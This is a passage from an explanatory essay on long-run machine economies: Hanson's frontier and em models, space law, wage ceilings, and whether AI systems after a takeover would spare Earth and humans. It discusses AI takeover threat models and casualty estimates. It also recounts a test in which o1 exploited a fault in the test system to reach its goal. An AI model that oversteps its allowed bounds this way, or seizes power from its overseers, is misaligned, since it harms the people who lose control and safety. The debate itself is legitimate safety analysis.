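How long this takes depends on the growth rate. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that the economy might somehow start to double every two weeks within this century. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff involves a four-year doubling of output. If power use grew at these rates, the times would be as follows.

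| Time to double | From 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output | From 1% dimming to darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (Hanson's extrapolation) | 20 months | 3 months |
| One year | 44 years | 7 years |
| Four years (Christiano's test) | 176 years | 27 years |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | About 1,000 years | About 155 years |

The first row is probably impossible for an economy of this size, because cargo takes months or years to cross the solar system. But if the economy doubled every year, a child born when the growth began could live to see it end. Earth has the long future implied by "a very long time" only at growth rates close to today's.

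Moravec's sentence is still true of the galaxy. Ten years after filling the solar system, a swarm that kept doubling every year would need about a thousand suns, and only about a dozen stars lie within ten light years. Since nothing travels faster than light, outward growth would have to slow sharply. This slowdown would not protect Earth, because machines that could no longer double by moving outwards would have more reason to use whatever remained in the solar system.

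The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that machines can increase their output only by using more power. Moravec expected them to get more computation out of each watt as well. If efficiency supplied half the doublings in output, the times in the table would be twice as long. The machines might also stop growing, or leave a gap in their collectors for Earth, which receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. But Earth would keep its sunlight only if every machine that could fill the gap left it open.

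### What a frontier rewards

Competition could make that kind of restraint rare. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks how colonists would behave after interstellar settlement had been spreading for so long that only the fastest were still at the front. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. Each seed flies a distance *x*, and a time *T* passes between one landing and the next, so the colonists advance at an average speed of *x*/*T*. They can go faster by launching sooner or flying faster, but then they can launch fewer seeds or they lose more of them on the way.

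Let *G* be the number of seeds a colony launches divided by the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. A lineage with *G* below 1 dies out, so the colonists at the front are those who achieve the highest *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

At the front, Hanson finds that *G*, the number of a colony's seeds that survive, is exactly 1. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds at a speed that lets one in a hundred survive, so *G* is 10. A rival launches 1,000 faster seeds, of which only one survives. The rival still replaces itself, and it reaches the next star first. After many generations, the colonists at the front spend almost nothing on luxuries and don't care what state they leave an oasis in. This happens even if the first colonists weren't greedy, as long as they varied, their descendants resembled them and nobody could hold the fast ones back.

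In Hanson's model, if seeds face a constant risk per mile, colonists at the front do not launch until growth at their current oasis has begun to slow. He infers that colonists with these preferences would use up the easy opportunities around Earth first, and would not leave our solar system in earnest until growth here had slowed too. This counts against the hope that the most aggressive machines would rush off to the stars and leave the solar system to milder ones.

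In his later essay, Hanson argues that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with few resources, because an invader would use more resources crossing interstellar space than it could gain. He concedes, though, that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis that nobody could capture. Earth would not have the protection of distance, because the asteroid belt is less than an hour away at the speed of light. Hanson also thinks a central power can restrain its colonists while it is growing and innovating quickly, since it can send a richer and more advanced expedition after any that misbehave. In Moravec's solar system, however, the fast-growing power is the swarm, so the machines would carry out the reprisals.

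How far selection would go is uncertain. *Space races* points out that Hanson assumes short hops and therefore many generations, whereas settlers who travelled very long distances would go through few generations and might behave differently. A swarm that filled the solar system within a human lifetime might likewise descend from a few lineages that had kept most of their original goals. In that case, the motives people gave the machines before they left would matter more than any later effect of the frontier. Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

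### Who owns an asteroid

Hanson's 1998 model assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled places, and present law is fairly close to that. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which more than 110 states have joined, forbids nations to appropriate any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. Most lawyers think this also rules out private ownership of an asteroid, since no state has the power to grant it.

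A 2015 law in the United States lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own laws on space resources. Supporters compare this with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would instead put such resources under international management, but fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The distinction between owning the material and owning the asteroid would hardly matter if a self-copying colony turned its whole asteroid into machines, because its parent could then claim all the material.

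Article VI applies more directly to Moravec's wildlife. It makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise their activities. An orphaned division would therefore remain the responsibility of its parent company's government, and a liquidator would presumably treat it as an asset to sell. Ex-humans fit the treaty less well, because it is unclear which government should supervise people who have renounced their ties to all of them. Governments that claimed a belt of empty space around Earth as a buffer would breach Article II, though any state may leave the treaty on a year's notice.

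Governments have the most power over a colony before launch. They can refuse to license self-copying machines, or require the parent company to name a guardian for them first. Once the colony is established on its asteroid, a government can still revoke the licence by radio, but it needs other machines to enforce the order.

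## Humans as owners in Hanson's emulation economy

The economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which humans and machines share the Earth and its laws. Humans lose their jobs but keep their property, and they live on it because the machines' work makes it enormously valuable. Moravec, by contrast, thought competition would squeeze human owners out.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be extremely hard. Engineers would instead learn to scan a brain piece by piece and run a model of it on a computer, much as programmers can move old software to a new machine without understanding how it works. The result is an emulation, or em, a computer copy of a particular person's brain that can do that person's work. Most of Hanson's conclusions follow from the fact that anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of an em.

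### One willing lawyer

Hanson's example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, her job or her spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could even start in debt, borrowing to buy its computer and repaying the loan from its wages.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an em can cover its running costs and its loan with $10,000. Making another copy is worthwhile as long as the pay exceeds $10,000, so copying continues until the pay falls close to that amount. Most lawyers might refuse to be copied, but wages would still fall, because copies of one able lawyer who accepts can fill every vacancy. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are now more contract lawyers than before.

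The ems who multiply are therefore capable people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders speed up this selection by looking for them. Hanson did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, since a line of copies that multiplied recklessly would lose money in the long run. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of Hanson's later book asks whether em wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. In a reply beneath the review, a commenter who is apparently Hanson guesses about 10%.

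### The most a worker can earn

People compete with these ems for work, so, like the clerk in the earlier example, they can earn no more in a year than a machine costs to own and run. If the machine's price is $10,000 and its owner needs 20% a year to cover interest and depreciation, a worker can earn at most $2,000 a year, however skilled. If the machine also uses $500 of electricity a year, the limit is $2,500.

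In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson derives a general version. If the machine's price is *P*, the interest rate is *r*, and the price of new machines falls at a yearly rate *d*, then:

wage ceiling = *P* × (*r* + *d*)

The *d* term accounts for the value a machine loses when a cheaper one comes out. If a machine costs $10,000, interest is 5% and prices are falling at 35% a year, the ceiling is $4,000. Prices falling at this rate halve every two years, so the ceiling drops to $2,000 after two years and $1,000 after four.

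The ceiling matters only once a machine can do the whole job. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compares human tasks to a landscape that a rising sea of machine ability gradually floods. People whose tasks machines can't yet do often gain. Mass-produced cars, for example, raised the pay of machinists and designers but lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. Ems would have roughly the same strengths as people, so the sea would flood most of a wide plateau at once. If Hanson is right about the plateau, wages could rise through decades of automation and then fall steeply, and the earlier rise would give workers no warning.

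### What the owners gain

Hanson's growth model has three inputs: labour, computers and all other capital. He supposes that 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%, 1% more computers by 0.02%, and 1% more of the other capital by 0.5%. The population grows at 1.5% a year, general technology improves at 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of 34.7%. While computers only help people with their work, the economy grows at:

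(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once computers can do people's jobs, labour becomes something a factory can make. Its weight of 0.25 then moves from the slow-growing population to the rapidly cheapening computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

In Hanson's emulation economy, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Human wages fall with the price of computers, halving every two years. But people who keep a constant share of the economy's capital see their income grow by 45% a year.

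Suppose a woman earns $40,000 from her job and $5,000 from investments when machines match her abilities. Five years later, her job pays about $7,000 and her investments, if she has kept her share, pay about $47,000. Her total income is lower than before for the first four years and higher after that. A neighbour with the same job and no investments has only the $7,000.

In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify early by saving more, buying shares and real estate, and perhaps trading part of their future wages for other assets. This is sensible for people who can do it. But the poorest half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth, so humans could be very rich on average while billions of them had almost nothing.

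Hanson thought governments should tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and give the proceeds to the people who lose out. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. In the same essay he warned that especially heavy taxes on ems could provoke a revolt. The people who most need the revenue would therefore have to hope for a moderate tax, which might still raise plenty in an economy growing at 45% a year.

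### A month or eighteen

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes much faster growth, with output doubling about once a month. Part of his evidence is a 3D printer that can make half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

Hanson also relies on the past jumps in growth that gave him a two-week doubling time for the space frontier. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he estimates that the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming one. He concludes that the next economy would double in a week to a month, but dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by those ratios gives three weeks to three months.

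Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and colleague of Hanson's, calls this the book's craziest claim. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that bottlenecks such as zoning and scarce natural resources would hold growth back, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that monthly doubling means overcoming bottlenecks at an ever faster rate.

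Caplan's argument is stronger. A printer in a workshop is weak evidence about how quickly mines, ports and power grids can double, and two earlier jumps are a small sample to extrapolate from. But human owners don't need monthly doubling to get rich. At Hanson's older figure of one doubling every 18 months, their capital would grow a hundredfold in ten years, and they would have time to change their laws. With monthly doubling, the same growth would take about seven months.

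### Rich, slow and out of town

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Typical ems would run at a thousand times human speed and find even a short delay in a conversation tedious, so they would have good reason to live close together. In 1994 Hanson calculated that an em in a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than a person on 16 watts of power, and that billions of such ems could live and work in one high-rise building. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects the cities to be near cold seas because so much computing gives off a great deal of heat, and he suggests that the first might be in Norway.

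Hanson describes the humans outside these cities as marginalised, which Caplan thinks is a bizarre word for people who own nearly everything. Caplan points out that if foragers and subsistence farmers held 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company. He expects humans to be "ultimately in charge" of ems, the way shareholders are in charge of a company's workers. Hanson agrees that humans could own most of the em world for a while, and so decide how its spare resources are spent.

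The difference in speed makes Caplan's comparison doubtful. Humans in this model keep a great deal of wealth but probably very little authority. To managers who think a thousand times faster than humans, a human board that meets every three months would seem to meet once every 250 years. Hanson expects fast machine organisations to push aside slow human committees and regulators. The owners would have to hire fast ems to watch the other fast ems, and would have no practical way to check the watchers' work.

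### Why ems might respect the deeds

Hanson also has to explain why ems would not simply take humans' property. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares choosing future machines to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree would want cheap goods, good company and safety from theft, and would not choose the country by surveying its people's moral opinions. He thinks people should judge very capable machines the same way. Machines need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covers human property, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in whatever strange world the machines build.

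An em who wants her savings to be safe needs courts and records that people trust. If a court lets ems confiscate a human's shares, she can't be sure it will protect other owners, including her.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson adds that the young and strong could rob retirees today but do not. A majority would have to organise the robbery, and each member would fear becoming a victim the next time. Well-connected victims would also hear about it early and could retaliate or suggest somebody else to rob. He says this protection depends on machines staying integrated with human society and gaining power gradually and peacefully.

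People also spare retirees out of kindness, which machines may lack. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines how much of the argument holds without kindness. The paper describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. To break that promise, a conspirator must recruit the holders of most of the society's power before any recruit reports the plot, which is hard for selfish machines too. Human weakness matters little if there are many strong parties and no small group of them can decide the outcome. Ten million machines would find it much harder to make a deal than three that held most of the world's power.

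The same post identifies a serious weakness in the argument. If there is an obvious line between humans and machines, everyone may expect the machines to side with each other, so the conspirators hardly need to recruit anyone in secret. They also have less reason to fear becoming the next targets, because targeting only humans is a natural place to stop. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, all under one legal system.

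Hanson's em economy divides humans from ems, who live in separate cities, think at a different speed, and soon need nothing that humans make. In 1994 he warned that groups who live apart fight more often than groups who mix, and he advised against banishing ems to space or the seas. In his book, rents, heat and speed separate the two groups without any law requiring it.

Hanson suggests that retired ems would give human owners some protection. Ems who can no longer compete slow down to save money and live on their investments. Like humans, they are slow, idle owners who are vulnerable to faster minds. Working ems who hope to retire therefore have a reason to protect such owners in general, and excluding humans would require a deliberate exception.

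Shared law also protects owners better against theft than against taxation. Ems could respect property rights and still vote for a 90% tax on people who do no work. In 1994 Hanson thought "one man, one vote" would have to change substantially once people could copy themselves, but whoever changed it would also be deciding how safe human wealth was.

### Which minds get copied

Caplan's main objection is that Hanson is wrong about which people would be copied. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes him as saying that the whole analysis depends on this. Caplan thinks employers would choose humble workaholics with little personal life and treat them as slaves. Hanson replied that slaves have seldom been very productive, and that nobody motivates the few hundred most productive people in the world by threatening to hurt them. Caplan answered that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear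 of execution and delivered a bomb quickly.

Hanson's better reply, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the earliest scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment as ems or be killed against their will. Early volunteers with rare skills could presumably bargain for legal rights before they agreed. Later volunteers would have less to bargain with once scanning was routine.

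In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: A Succinct Assessment*, Caplan thinks human owners would be safe if ems were psychologically robot-like, but that human-like ems, which are the kind Hanson describes, would probably do terrible things to them. He calculates that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in a single human year is about 40%, because so many em generations pass in that time.

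Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, and says he can tell little about what comes after. Caplan complained, fairly, that this did not address his arithmetic.

Caplan's arithmetic has weak points. A 40% risk in a year requires about a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical speed, with thirty subjective years to a generation, there would be 33, and the annual risk would be about 15%, which is still alarming for someone hoping for a long retirement. Caplan also treats the risk in each generation as independent. If there were instead a 90% chance that ems would never rob humans, and a 10% chance that they were the kind of people who would, with a 5% risk in each generation, the first generation's risk would still be 0.5%, but the total could never exceed 10%. However, Caplan expects the danger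 to grow as later ems lose touch with humans, which seems likely if they live in separate cities.

### Land that machines also want

Humans could keep all their legal rights and still be unable to afford to live. Caplan (2011) summarized his agreement with Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon, an economist, thought that growing populations make people richer. A reader called Vladimir objected that Caplan had forgotten the rent that people without land would have to pay.

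The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz develop this worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). Machines that bid up a fixed factor such as land raise the price of food and other goods that take a lot of land to produce. A worker whose wage stays the same can then buy less each year. People with no assets may eventually be unable to live on their wages, even though the economy is larger than ever.

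In a hypothetical town of a hundred people and a hundred equal plots, ten people own all the plots. Everyone earns $30,000 a year from work, and a plot rents for $10,000, leaving each tenant $20,000. Then computing firms find they can earn $50,000 a year from a plot, and rents rise to match. The ninety tenants can't afford this even with their entire wages.

A tax can undo the damage because landowners cannot respond by reducing the supply of land. Suppose the town taxes away the $40,000 increase in rent on every plot and divides the money equally among the hundred people. Each tenant now has $70,000, pays $50,000 in rent and has $20,000 left, the same as before the machines came. The landowners are also exactly as well off as before. Anyone willing to live on half a plot can rent the other half to machines and gain $25,000 a year. If machines later push the rent to $5 million, the payment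 rises with it, unlike a pension fixed in dollars.

This works only while wages stay high. If machines also push wages down to the $2,000 ceiling, a tenant with a $40,000 payment cannot afford a $50,000 plot, and the town must also tax something else, such as the firms' profits. The landowners also have a strong reason to oppose the land tax, since they would be very rich without it.

A plot of land can support far more thinking by ems than by people. Feeding one person for a year takes roughly 300 square metres of very good wheat land. Covered with solar panels, the same plot could supply about 3 kilowatts on average, enough for nearly 190 of Hanson's 16-watt ems. At 260 times human speed, they would do as much thinking as almost 50,000 people. Hanson's hardware is speculative, but ems could still outbid a farmer for the land even if real machines were a thousand times less efficient.

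Hanson's dense cities would spare the countryside for a time. Most ems want to live near other ems, so rents would become extremely high in the cities but might stay modest a few hundred kilometres away. However, the cities would need power and materials from outside, and their heat would spread beyond them. If humanity's power use doubled every month from today's 20 terawatts, it would pass 1,200 terawatts within six months. The waste heat would then warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. With a doubling every 18 months, this would take about nine years. More efficient computers would delay it, and Hanson has suggested designs that run much cooler.

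Hanson doesn't claim that the arrangement would last. The Reason review quotes him as saying that the economies that succeed the ems "could fill the Earth within a few objective decades".

### Ownership without emulations

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but AI systems built in other ways already do much of the office work that Hanson expected ems to do. This weakens his argument about law, because these systems have no human relatives and may never retire. The wage ceiling still applies, because it depends only on what the replacement costs.

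In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo finds a similar ceiling on wages for AI in general. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy could do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest. A person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to reproduce her work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

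Workers' share of income can shrink toward zero without their wages falling. If the computing power needed to replace a teacher would earn $50,000 elsewhere, and that amount stays the same while the economy grows a thousandfold, she still earns $50,000. Workers fare worse in Hanson's model because he assumes that machines keep getting cheaper without limit, whereas in Restrepo's long run an extra unit of computing power keeps producing the same amount. Even in Restrepo's model, the teacher could struggle if competition from machines raised her rent.

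In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who the owners would be. In the past, a new factory needed workers, so as capital grew, wages rose and the return on capital tended to fall. This limited how far the rich could pull ahead. If robots can staff the factory, more capital no longer raises wages, and large fortunes can keep growing faster than everyone else's income, especially if the rich also save more. Poor countries would lose too, because they could no longer attract investors with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel favour an internationally coordinated, steeply progressive tax on capital. Tax havens would undercut it, as they would Moravec's pensions.

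People may go on paying for human company, care and performance whatever machines can do, and Hanson's growth model includes a case like this. If services that only humans can provide keep 5% of total output, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise along with it. Labour's share drops from 25% to 5%, so wages first fall to a fifth of their old level, but they recover in about five years. This result depends on rich customers who care whether a human serves them, and there may be few of those if machines do most of the spending.

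Today's fortunes also might not carry over to a machine economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that people who own most of today's capital may fail to acquire tomorrow's, which could consist of assets such as AI systems and computing power that they don't understand well enough to buy. Some landed aristocrats made this mistake when industry arrived. Beren doubts that investors could avoid the problem with an index fund that buys a little of everything, because he doubts that anyone could index the whole economy. A fund can buy only what is for sale. If the most profitable machine enterprises finance themselves and never sell shares, a human investor could own the entire stock market and still have a shrinking part of the economy, even if no machine breaks the law.

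## Whether machines would leave Earth by choice

In Hanson's scenario, human owners have to live beside machines that bid for their land, and Moravec expected the machines in space to want Earth eventually. Neither problem arises if machines prefer to live elsewhere. People would then keep Earth without having to defend it, because no one else would want it.

The idea that machines might choose to leave Earth is older than the electronic computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of writing about evolving machines, describes John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine", in which a machine leaves the planet so that people can learn to live independently again. More recent writers instead give machines selfish reasons to leave.

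### The attractions of space

The German neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks machines will leave Earth for the resources in space. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he writes that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than Earth's "thin film of biosphere". According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told an audience in 2016 that trillions of self-copying robot factories would occupy the asteroid belt by 2050 and that humans would not play a big role there. Teslarati reports that he thinks machines will probably lose interest in people once they are smarter than us. He expects them to find other superintelligences more interesting.

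The British astronomer Martin Rees argues in *On the Future* (2018) that electronic minds need no atmosphere and may prefer weightlessness, which would let them build huge but light structures. A sheet of solar panels a kilometre wide needs thousands of supports on Earth but only a thin frame in orbit. Rees therefore expects the most powerful minds to develop in deep space, not on Earth or Mars. Moravec made a similar point in 1978.

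These are good reasons for machines to go into space, but they don't imply that machines would leave Earth. A program that moves to the asteroids can leave a copy running on Earth, and the copy will have its own uses for the planet. Earth would be safe only if every machine able to exploit it preferred to be elsewhere.

Schmidhuber himself gives a reason to doubt that all machines would leave. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that users will give self-improving machines many different goals, some of them in conflict with human ones, and that physics and the available resources will eventually determine which goals win. A machine with no interest in Earth would then compete with machines that are interested in it. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he noted that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and said this would change. Machines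 that collect the rest of the light could collect Earth's share too, which could harm people even if the machines had lost interest in them.

People may also want to live in space themselves. Centauri Dreams (2025) accepts that machines are far ahead at exploiting the solar system but hopes they will show people how to follow, perhaps by extending the whole biosphere beyond Earth. If machines took everything outside Earth, humans would lose that future even if the machines left Earth alone.

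### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to test whether computers in space make economic sense. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres on the ground use by the tens of thousands. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. As of late 2026, the industry has launched only small demonstrations.

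The main attraction of space is sunlight. Google estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as the same panel on the ground. But customers have recently paid well over $1,000 a kilogram for launches. Google's researchers calculated that the price would have to fall to about $200, perhaps in the mid-2030s, before launching and running a data centre in orbit cost about as much as the electricity for one on Earth.

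Vacuum also suits computers less well than Rees's argument suggests. It insulates them, so they can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 20 °C radiates at most about 420 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator panels at that temperature, even if both sides of every panel gave off heat. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but on Earth air and water remove much of the heat cheaply.

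These projects give Schmidhuber some support, since they show that companies short of power and building permits will look beyond Earth. They are weak evidence about whether machines would leave, because the chips are made on Earth and the customers live there too. Philip Johnston, who heads Starcloud, told Murphy, in *Forecast 2050*, that using the resources of the Moon and then the asteroid belt was more like 20 to 30 years away. He thinks it would make sense to make solar panels and chips on the Moon, because lifting them from there to low Earth orbit takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to lift them from Earth. Until such factories exist, a machine economy has to grow mostly on Earth, whatever the machines want in the long run.

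### Machines with reasons to stay

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, expected machines to stay on Earth and look after it. The hypothesis holds that living things help keep Earth fit for life, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than people and might see us much as we see plants. He thought they would still need a cool planet, because an ocean world much hotter than about 50 °C would be too hostile even for electronics. Machines and living things would therefore share an interest in preserving the biosphere.

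In this model, people are safe because machines need life to cool the planet, which protects people better than indifference would. But forests and plankton do the cooling, and they would continue to do so without people. Machines might also find a substitute. Blocking 2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would offset a good deal of warming, and would take a sunshade slightly smaller than Argentina. That would be an enormous project for people, but a small one for machines that could build factories across the asteroid belt.

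*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which machines stay on Earth. AI systems built to run companies take over the government and keep the surviving humans entertained while building a robot economy that no longer needs people. They then harvest the biosphere, including people, as fuel and as material for carbon-based machines. Carbon alone would be a weak motive, since the oceans hold roughly seventy times as much of it as all living things do. But living things are spread over the surface, where they are easy to reach, so machines that prioritized speed might harvest them anyway.

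People could also try to keep machines on Earth but out of the way by selling them land deep underground. The idea has some appeal because people would keep the farmland and be paid for rock they don't use.

Energy would limit the size of an underground machine economy. Earth's interior releases about 47 terawatts of heat across the whole planet, little more than twice what humanity uses now. An economy that needed more would have to bring power down from the surface or use nuclear fuel, and nearly all of that energy would come back up as heat. The machines could therefore warm the fields above even if they stayed within the boundaries they had bought. Selling them underground space also depends on their continuing to honour the deeds, so it would suit a modest machine population under a working legal system better than a fast-growing one without law.

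### The price of Earth's sunlight

If machines fill the space around the Sun, sparing Earth would cost them very little. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* its light covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore:

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10^6 m)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10^11 m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the common view that machines would spare Earth because this share is so small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that the same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could send $77 to any stranger who asked and hardly notice,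 but he has no wish to, so he doesn't.

The size of the solar system therefore matters much less than what the machines want. If they wanted people to live, they wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues that a machine could kill everyone without attacking anyone, by enclosing the Sun and so freezing the biosphere. Earth probably wouldn't freeze, because most of the machines' energy would end up as waste heat, which collectors inside Earth's orbit would radiate outwards. Earth might therefore stay roughly as warm as it is now, but it would be dark, so crops would still fail.

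Soares adds that an indifferent machine might burn the biosphere for fuel. All living things hold roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, a little more than Earth receives from the Sun in a day. The Sun gives off that much in about 50 millionths of a second. Machines that had spread around the Sun would gain almost nothing from burning the biosphere, though the fuel might be useful to machines still confined to Earth.

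Schmidhuber is right that most matter lies off Earth, but little of it is in the asteroids. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and the giant planets hold most of the rest of the solar system's mass. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets and the Moon, while the asteroid belt has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. Machines that needed a lot of rock and metal could use up the asteroids quite early.

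Earth's gravity would give it some protection from machines seeking raw material, because lifting a kilogram clear of the planet takes about 60 million joules, while lifting it off a typical asteroid takes almost no energy. But machines that captured the Sun's whole energy output would have enough to take Earth apart in about a week. Earth would also be at risk early on, when the machines' mines, factories and power stations were all here, because growing factories would use the material within reach even if there were much more around Jupiter.

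Some machines might be content with very little. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a fault in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it reveal the secret. The test shows that o1 persisted at an assigned task, but not that a machine would want all the sunlight. His point about the builders is stronger, because someone can still profit from making an ambitious machine however many easygoing ones there are.

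### Would slight concern be enough?

LessWrong commenters on the essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. One added that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. Another imagined a far more advanced machine replying that humans are one of its many predecessors, and that if it gave them an Earth, all the earlier AI models would want one too.

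Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, thinks the smallness of what machines would gain by killing humans matters more than Soares allows. In a comment on Soares's post, he guesses that it would give a machine between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a very slight preference for or against humans would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of human income is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment and respecting gods that most of their members doubt exist. Machines that people built and trained could easily have picked up some concern for people. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions.

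Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the main drawback of sparing humans, for the machines, is delay. He thinks they would have to expand more carefully, probably for less than a month. A month is about one part in 170 billion of the age of the universe, so patient machines with billions of years ahead of them would lose very little.

Greenblatt thinks the machines might also one day meet aliens who value humans and would trade for their survival. He also considers "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate predict what the others want and act on it, expecting the others to do the same. Soares concedes that a machine might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, though people stored this way would not control anything. All of these possibilities are very speculative.

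Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that machines have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive fails to save them. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. After adding other dangers, such as deaths in the takeover itself, he estimates that a takeover by AIs that defy their developers' intentions would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about a quarter of the time. A reader who shares many of his intuitions commented that he could not give more than a 10–15% chance to machines caring even a little, and nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement.

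Slight concern for humans also might not help them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most slightly human-like preferences would not lead to a slightly nice future for humans. A machine that liked human conversation, for example, might build something that talked more entertainingly than people do. Even well-meant concern might save less than people hope. Greenblatt notes that a machine could boil the oceans and keep humans alive in a shelter, or keep them only as computer copies, and that either would require a smaller sacrifice from it than preserving the Earth.

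A machine might also care a little about humans yet be unwilling to give up even a little for them. Someone may sincerely want a rare beetle to survive but always prefer to give her next ten dollars to a children's hospital, so she never gives anything to protect the beetle, however rich she becomes. A machine that always preferred one more galaxy to the survival of humans would treat people the same way. Christiano's argument depends on machines dividing their resources among many purposes, as people do. That seems likely if training gives them a jumble of motives, and less likely if they later combine those motives into a single goal.

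Competition makes it riskier for machines to spare Earth. Suppose two equal groups of machines each double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to build its factories away from farmland. By the end of the pause, its rival is twice as big. The delay barely affects machines as a whole, but the kinder group could lose its independence. Christiano thinks conflict of this sort is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and Greenblatt also lists an industrial race among the cases in which slight concern for humans would not be enough to save them. This is a problem for the view that having many powers brings safety, because a single unrivalled machine can be kind at less risk to itself than one of a dozen competitors can. The competitors could all agree to leave Earth alone, but each would need to trust the others to keep the agreement.

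### Why gains from trade don't settle it

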